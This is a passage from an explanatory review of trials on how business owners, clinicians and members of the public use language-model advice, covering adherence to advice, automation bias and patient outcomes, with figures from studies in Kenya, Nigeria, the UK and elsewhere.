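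The evidence that the assistant hurt weaker businesses is thus considerably better than the evidence about how it did so. One plausible explanation is that their owners chose poorly among its suggestions, especially since weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar answers. But "weak" here means low revenue and profit, which can result from a bad location or a lack of capital as well as from bad judgement. An owner who can't afford gaming accessories may choose to offer a discount because it needs no money up front. In that case, the owner's lack of money, more than any lack of skill, would determine which advice they could use.

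### Why the weakest gained in one job and lost in another

The support agents and the Kenyan owners both used language models whose advice they could ignore, but one difference is how quickly they could check that advice. A support agent can read a suggested reply before sending it and often learns within minutes whether it helped. A shopkeeper who cuts prices may need weeks of sales to judge the result, and sales vary for many other reasons. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers using AI, workers who believe that an AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65% may hand over work they should have kept. Quick feedback would correct that belief, but a shopkeeper could hold it for months.

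Quick checking can't be essential, however. Participants in the photograph experiment never learned whether they were right, and the weakest still gained most. They could benefit without checking because the AI was better than nearly all of them and gave a single estimate for the exact photograph they were judging.

The two assistants also differed in how well their advice fit each case. The support assistant was trained on chats about the same company's products, and it gave no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data. The Kenyan assistant had only the information that owners typed, and their questions averaged about 14 words. It had no information about an owner's margins, rent or competitors unless the owner mentioned them. Cutting prices might be sensible for one stall and ruinous for the next, so owners had to supply the missing knowledge themselves. The researchers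 propose giving such tools more information about the user's business so that they can rule out unsuitable ideas.

Choosing among suggestions is a separate skill, and users of the Kenyan assistant needed far more of it. They received over 20 suggestions on average and could carry out only a few. For example, five suggestions might change an owner's profit by −10%, −5%, 0%, +5% and +15%. The average is +1%, so an evaluator who scored the whole list would find it slightly helpful. An owner who recognises the best idea gains 15%, while one who prefers the cheapest and most familiar may lose 10%. Both follow one suggestion in five, so their overall adherence is the same. In the formula, the first owner has a high c and a low w, and the second has a low c and a high w.

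The need claim therefore has to be revised for open-ended advice. The weaker Kenyan owners asked for advice as readily as the stronger ones and also seem to have acted on it. If Otis and colleagues are right, these owners lacked the judgement to pick the suggestions that met their need, and encouraging them to follow more advice would have made matters worse. Better calibration might not have been enough either, because knowing that you are bad at pricing is useful when an assistant gives one reliable price but does not help you choose which of five suggestions to trust.

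No one has yet tested these explanations against each other. The studies differ in what counted as success, how long it took to measure and which AI people used. Current models are also far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023. A direct test would give weaker owners either the full list of suggestions or a single one that an experienced mentor had picked from it. If the single suggestion removed the loss, choosing among suggestions would be the problem; otherwise, the advice itself or the owners' lack of money would be more likely causes.

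Much personal advice resembles the Kenyan case. The FCA's robo-adviser gave borrowers one correct plan for three known debts, but someone who asks a chatbot how to get out of debt may receive a list that includes a consolidation loan, a stricter budget, a second job and a call to a debt charity. The right choice depends on facts the person may not have mentioned, and a mistake may not become apparent for months. Health workers have also often failed to filter out bad advice, despite their professional training.

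## Clinical trials with health workers

When a health worker uses AI, the worker decides whether to follow the advice, but the patient bears the consequences. In the formula for benefit, c and w therefore describe the clinician, and G and L describe the patient. A clinician who dismisses a correct warning may never learn that the patient got worse, and the patient usually never learns of the warning. To show whether patients benefited, a study must measure their outcomes as well as what clinicians did.

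Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested who follows one AI system's advice and who benefits from it. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In January 2025 Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. Each time an officer completes a section of the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious one that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

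An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Automatic checks largely solve that problem, but officers still decide whether to follow the advice. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She could have left a yellow alert about his heart rate unopened, but it prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

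### How encouragement changed the response to alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 of these visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and marked the errors.

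After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

During the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts hardly acted on them. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of the notes still produced a red alert. It also ran the tool silently for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts and measured how often their visits would have ended in red. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups.

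In March, Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and trainers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers', which surprised many clinicians. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors, which had been 4% and could have been due to chance, grew to 13%.

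Encouragement may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also repaired the software. Early on, red alerts did not appear reliably, and many responses arrived too late to be useful. Penda cut the average delay to under three seconds and removed some unnecessary alerts. No group received the repairs without the encouragement, so the study can't separate their effects.

Ranking clinicians by their alerts could also teach them to write notes that trigger fewer alerts. Korom and colleagues consider a similar problem in their own trial, where the reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the visits but 22% when another OpenAI model did. The tool may have steered clinicians towards notes that such models rate highly.

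Some clinicians did not respond to encouragement. The left-in-red rate at the 10th percentile of clinicians fell from 20% to zero, while the rate at the 90th percentile rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians with the highest rates were disengaged. If these clinicians also made the most mistakes, this would support the need claim, but a high rate can come from making more mistakes or from ignoring more alerts. In either case, patients' protection depended on which clinician was on duty.

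The study did not detect a benefit to patients. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than two in five patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because some of them had wanted the medicines. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped to analyse it.

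### A trial that followed the patients

Four days after that study ended, Penda's clinics began a larger trial that measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each case.

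Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which means that the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool. (The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. When failures are this rare, an odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of risks.)

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions if the two groups' patients came from different clinics. This invented example has two clinics, one with sicker patients:

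| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 21 of 700 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 7 of 700 (1.0%) | 2 of 300 (0.7%) |
| Both clinics | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) |

The tool reduces failures in both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients it is used for attend the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results.

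The real trial had a similar imbalance. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but only 9% in the other group, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. The adjusted analysis allowed each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, so a few officers with unusually many failures could also have raised the tool group's raw failure rate without affecting the adjusted result as much. Agweyu and colleagues don't say which explanation is right or publish the failure counts for each clinic that would settle it.

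The adjusted estimate is the better one because it compares more similar patients, but it is too imprecise to show a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of 16 clinics, but some of this agreement arises because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

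### Why better notes may not help patients much

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%. If failures also fell by 13%, a standard calculation that allows for similarities among patients of the same officer suggests a trial would need roughly 130,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR the number was about 139,000.

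Most patients in primary care also have little to gain. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions get better by themselves. For these patients, G is close to zero however good the advice is, so a benefit to the few with serious illnesses is hard to see in the average.

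Reviewers preferred the notes of officers who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, these notes had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan. But specific aspects of care showed no clear improvement, including the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the diagnosis of high blood pressure and the referral of malnourished children. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, which may have improved the notes more than the care. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

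The trial may have understated the tool's effect for two reasons. It added no incentives to follow the alerts, although the earlier study had found that clinicians largely ignored them at first. It also began soon after that study, in almost the same clinics, so some officers in the group without the tool may have used it that spring and learned from it.

If clinicians are reluctant to use a tool, it can be impossible to judge how well the tool works, as in a British trial of an AI stethoscope. Researchers randomly gave the device to half of the participating general practices. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) reports that those practices detected no more heart failure than the others (a ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.02) and that doctors used the stethoscope less over time. Among patients whom doctors did examine with it, detection was 2.3 times as high as among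 similar patients in the other practices. But that comparison is not randomised, and doctors may have used the stethoscope when they already suspected a heart problem.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The Kenyan trial also shows directly how officers responded to advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They considered 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

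Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so complete rejection can explain at most a third of the 716 unjustified decisions. Even if all 232 rejections and all 195 cases of full adherence were unjustified, at least 289 of the 573 partial responses, or just over half, must have been unjustified too. The true share is probably much higher, since following good advice in full is seldom a mistake. Officers often seem to have accepted the easier part of a recommendation and left out something that mattered.

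Some of these decisions may have been more sensible than they looked. The reviewers worked from written records, while the officer could see the patient and might know a drug was out of stock. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. NPR reports that Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. A clinician seeing five or six patients an hour may reasonably skip some advice that is correct but unimportant.

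Still, the expert panel's disagreement with seven in ten decisions is strong evidence of under-reliance. The published totals provide less evidence about over-reliance, because only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate and the totals don't include how many of those the officers followed. A tool that gives bad advice more often would better test whether health workers can filter it out.

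### Reviewers at a desk and physicians at the bedside

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested LLM feedback on care plans in Kano, Nigeria. The plans were written by 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and often run rural clinics without a doctor. For each of 660 patients, the health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback on it from an LLM and revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and the health worker's plans did not affect the treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. A software error spoiled the blinding for the first 169 patients, so the ratings come only from the later ones.

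After reading the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said that the LLM had helped them provide better care for 95%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that figure by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The feedback reduced the share of plans that left out a needed medicine from 38% to 36%, but it raised the number of useless tests from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

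Laboratory results support the physicians' assessment. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a health worker had ordered them. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. One of the 27 anaemia tests they added was positive, a lower rate than the researchers found by testing everyone with symptoms.

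Three academic doctors who reviewed 59 of the cases on paper judged that the feedback cut the share of plans containing an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The physicians who had examined those patients saw a fall of only 4 points, from 93%, which could be due to chance. The researchers had picked these cases because the physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or the two versions as very different, so the size of the disagreement may not be typical.

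The academic doctors also had the physicians' notes and the test results, so they knew the basic facts. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM had recommended more treatment. The academic doctors, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risks. Or the physicians, who had met the patients, may have realised that these patients were unlikely to keep up a demanding treatment. We can't determine from the study which group was right.

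The Kenyan results are harder to interpret because physicians judged the care by reading notes, both when they found reductions of 16% and 13% in errors and when they gave better ratings in the later trial. An LLM that prompts a clinician to write more will tend to improve the notes even if the patient's care stays the same. The reductions may be real, but they would be stronger evidence of better care if someone had also examined the patients.

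### Could the health workers tell good advice from bad?

The LLM in Nigeria made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed 34% of them. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM to classify whether each recommendation would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Of the recommendations that health workers followed, 58% brought the plan closer, which is only slightly better than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

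Dividing the published counts gives rough values of c and w, if we treat the physician's plan as correct:

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |

Although the average doesn't show it, health workers could often tell good advice from bad when it concerned prescriptions or what to say to the patient. They could hardly do so when it concerned tests. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, so a recommendation that departs from it isn't always wrong. The health workers may also have been more careful than usual, because the researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed.

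Following only part of a recommendation could be worse than ignoring it. In one case, the LLM told the health worker to start treatment only if a malaria test was positive. The health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

Some of the bad advice resulted from the health workers' notes. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient, its recommendations about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Better notes would help, as more detailed questions might have helped the Kenyan business owners, but someone would still need to filter the advice.

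### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Fully qualified doctors also follow wrong advice, even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

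The loss on the three affected cases was probably about twice as large, since half of the recommendations were sound. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only the doctors who consulted it, their loss on those cases was around 40 points. But every doctor in the trial could consult AI advice, so the comparison combines the harm of wrong advice with the missed benefit of right advice, and it can't show how the doctors would have done unaided.

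*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved alone. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest results by level of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

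| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but more than doubled their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. As with financial literacy in the Boston video experiment, knowledge mainly lowered w. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion.

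These figures probably exaggerate how often doctors would be misled in practice, because the study first built up trust in the AI and then had it give wrong advice in nearly a third of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7%. It counted only errors that would have been unlikely without the AI, whereas the mammogram figures include some that the radiologists would have made anyway. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent in the pathology experiment, but it seemed to make them more severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the design of the tool and how accountable people are for the result.

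### Inexperienced clinicians and their patients

Clinicians who are most misled by wrong AI advice also tend to gain the most from correct advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no clear improvement. The pattern isn't universal, though. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors have the most to gain and the most to lose, but in its own data on collapsed lungs, emergency specialists gained 42.6 points in subtle cases.

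Doctors also seem to recognise when they need help. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) asked nine primary care doctors to write plans for 200 invented patients and then showed them an AI's recommendation. The doctors left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases, where their initial plans were worst. The share of plans that met guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% in specialist cases. This contradicts the need claim, at least for good advice and invented patients. Google researchers ran the study, and a Google model graded the plans. Because it graded them against guidelines, the study doesn't show whether real patients would have benefited.

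The vulnerability claim takes a different form here because a sick person with no savings may be harmed by a clinician's excessive trust in AI without ever having used it. Abaluck and colleagues point out that community health extension workers are often the main providers in rural and underserved areas of Nigeria. If the least trained clinicians are the most likely to follow wrong advice, and they treat the patients with the fewest alternatives, w and L will rise together even if no patient is especially trusting. None of these studies tested this link directly, which would require recording both the clinician's training and how badly a mistake would hurt each patient.

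### Improving on bad advice in sepsis

Doctors may sometimes make good use of bad advice. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations appeared better than the original doctors' decisions overall but no better in some kinds of complex case, so *a* in the formula was lowest where doctors were most likely to want help.

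The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex cases. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment, and a decision counted as optimal if they had given it the highest rating for that case. Each physician saw one type of advice, assigned at random, and also decided one case without advice.

| Type of advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
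|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also seem to have done 9 points better than unaided physicians, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference between a single recommendation and a list of options to avoid is less likely to be due to chance. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less direct advice to protect doctors' independent judgement, but it did not.

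A recommendation made physicians more likely to choose exactly the treatment it named, and this effect was about as strong for poor recommendations as for good ones, so physicians were not simply rejecting bad advice. The difference was in how often they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about drugs. This share fell from 49% to 21% when the advice was good and rose from 26% to 39% when it was poor, though that rise on its own could be due to chance. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that surprising advice prompted physicians to reconsider the case and adapt the recommendation. Some physicians described doing this, including one who felt that "someone else was watching over me".

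Most people move only part of the way towards any advice, which could explain some of this. When the advice was poor, the neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away, so physicians who moved part of the way would have landed on the right answer without noticing that the recommendation was wrong. They moved to neighbouring treatments less often when the advice was good, which suggests that they had some ability to judge it. But with only six cases, the results may depend heavily on where the best treatments happened to lie.

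Partial adherence had opposite results in the two settings. It seems to have helped specialists correct a poor recommendation about sepsis, but Kenyan officers who followed sound warnings only in part often left out something important. Partial adherence is also possible only when a decision allows for compromise. A doctor can give less fluid than an AI recommends, but there is no useful midpoint between going to hospital and staying at home. Many people now discuss that choice with a chatbot before any clinician is involved.

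## Experiments with people who asked chatbots about health and personal problems

People with new symptoms must first decide whether to seek care and how urgently. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people make this decision. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

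The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, each based on a different model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The Command R+ chatbot searched the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website, so the trial compares chatbots with people's usual sources rather than with no help. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person.

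The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Right course of action | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 64.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| Command R+ alone | 55.5% | 90.8% |
| People using one of these models | at most 44.2% | at most 34.5% |
| People using their usual sources | about 43% | just under half |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people in the control group, who didn't have one. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and was also more likely to name the most dangerous possibilities.

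The models' near-perfect scores are for naming conditions. They chose the right course of action only 56% of the time on average, so people who always copied a fully informed model would still have been wrong about 44% of the time. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and participants in naming conditions, because an answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched. This favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

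### Where the correct answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for conditions the chatbots had mentioned. The models could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations with users. Participants named one in at most 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the models' answers to the full scenario and their suggestions in conversation, and by at least another 34 between those suggestions and the users' final answers.

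Some of the first loss occurred because users described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

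The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user provided more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency line, although the participants were in the UK.

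Small differences in how people described their symptoms could greatly change the chatbot's advice. Two people described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign of a bleed, so the advice differed for a reason. But the first user had no way of knowing to mention this.

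The second, larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. The Nigerian health workers were about as bad at filtering an LLM's recommendations, and the weaker Kenyan business owners may have had the same difficulty with their lists.

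Some participants judged the chatbot by how it sounded. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited what the chatbot could tell them. A few used it well, including one who noticed that the chatbot had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and guided it to the right conclusion.

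Participants didn't seem to notice how little the chatbots had helped. People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. A company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction would have missed the problem.

Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education, medical expertise and experience with LLMs, and tested in a supplement whether these had distorted the comparison between groups. The article itself reports no results by education or experience, so its averages don't show whether the users who most needed help lost more correct answers than others did.

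### Why exam questions and simulated patients gave the wrong impression

Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with how well people had done using that model. The models nearly always scored higher than the people, and usually passed the exam. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users' success rate was below 20%. A model's score on the exam questions for a condition barely predicted how well its users did.

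An exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it and usually offers a short list of answers, so nobody has to decide which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to believe. Those are the two steps at which the correct answers were lost. The comparison between exam scores and users' results is also imprecise because some conditions had very few questions (tinnitus had six), so a somewhat stronger link could have gone undetected.

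Tests with simulated patients should come closer to real use, since they involve a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both rates were well above those of the real participants.

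The simulated patients' results also didn't show which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing a course of action, real people scored only two or three points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten scenarios per model.

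The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot write different messages and draw different conclusions from the replies. An LLM told to forget its medical knowledge probably still describes symptoms in a sensible order and recognises a good suggestion. An evaluator who relies on simulated patients therefore risks testing the chatbot on unusually skilled users.

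### Complete descriptions were not enough

In a German experiment reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers avoided the problem of incomplete descriptions by entering the symptoms themselves. They asked 600 people without medical training whether they would seek emergency care, make a doctor's appointment or treat themselves at home for symptoms that real patients had described. The researchers then showed each person advice from either ChatGPT, which had received the patient's full description, or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, and let them choose again.

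ChatGPT's advice still didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 54.8% before they saw it and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, not far below the score of about 70% that Ada got by itself.

Most of Ada's advantage came from cases that people could safely treat at home. Participants tended to send such patients to a doctor. The Ada group judged 13.1% of these cases correctly before seeing Ada's advice and 36.9% afterwards. In the ChatGPT group, the share fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. People who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice mostly chose more urgent care.

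Accuracy gives equal weight to an unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency, although the second can be fatal. In the ChatGPT group, the share of emergencies that people recognised rose from 68.2% to 90.9%. This rise could be due to chance, because only about 22 people in the group had an emergency to judge. If it is real, ChatGPT may have prevented the errors with the largest L while causing many with a small L. Bean and colleagues found no clear sign that chatbots made people more cautious. Participants in all four groups of their study tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, perhaps because more of the study's scenarios were serious.

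Kopka and colleagues also report how often people followed right advice and resisted wrong advice, which would give c and w directly, but the published counts can't be correct. They include 170 people who started out wrong and received right advice from Ada, but only about 141 of the 301 people in that group started out wrong. For ChatGPT, the paper reports 38 out of 52 as 57%, when it is 73%. The overall accuracy figures don't depend on these counts.

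In a separate set of 24 interviews, people who felt sure about the symptoms said they would decide without looking anything up. One participant, who thought the symptoms were water retention, would have consulted neither the internet nor an AI. The claim about confidence therefore also applies to whether people seek advice at all, which experiments can't detect if they give everyone advice. Other people became confused when the advice contradicted their first impression, and chose to see a doctor quickly.

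### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The models in these trials are now old, and newer ones judge urgency better on their own. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 63.6% when they had to answer in a rigid format and 70.1% when the question was worded naturally. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 81.5% with natural wording. The study involved no members of the public, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the British trial's 56% because the cases differed.

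A better model would reduce the first loss more easily than the second. It could ask about missing symptoms and make fewer mistakes, but users would still have to adopt its suggestions. In the British trial, users named a relevant condition at most half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. If a new chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation and users still named one in only half of them, they would do roughly as well as people using a search engine. For users to do much better, the chatbot would also have to make clear which suggestions deserved attention.

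Users with some medical training may already be able to use chatbots well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those who could use an LLM picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who couldn't. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the LLM users and none of the others were right. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can tell whether a suggested diagnosis fits, but they still had much to gain from an LLM because these diseases are hard to recognise unaided.

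The most relevant newer trial is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, in which 6,360 adults each judged one of 48 short cases. They answered first on their own, then again after using either a search engine or a DeepSeek model. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 physicians and four models working alone, so the trial could measure the same gap as the British one with a much larger sample. The registry entry lists the trial as completed on 1 July 2025 but contains no results.

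Two of the trial's exclusion rules will matter for interpreting its results, which have not yet appeared. The trial excludes people who gave answers such as "don't know", who may be those most in need of help. It also excludes people who finished in under six minutes in the LLM group, but under three minutes in the search group. If people who rush do worse, the higher limit removes more of them from the LLM group and makes the LLM look better.

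In a Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), participants used an AI agent in the Google Health App to prepare for their own upcoming medical appointments rather than for invented cases. Three groups used the same screens, but the agent had different hidden instructions for each group. The comparison can show which instructions work best, but not whether patients are better off with an agent than without one.

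The published trials in which untrained people used chatbots to judge symptoms tested models from 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, but there is no good evidence yet that the gap has narrowed for the general public.

### What patients at a Chinese hospital did with a chatbot's advice

Written scenarios can't show whether people use a chatbot's advice when they see a doctor. In the hospital trial by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, patients with access to a chatbot received fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests, and the conversations help explain why.

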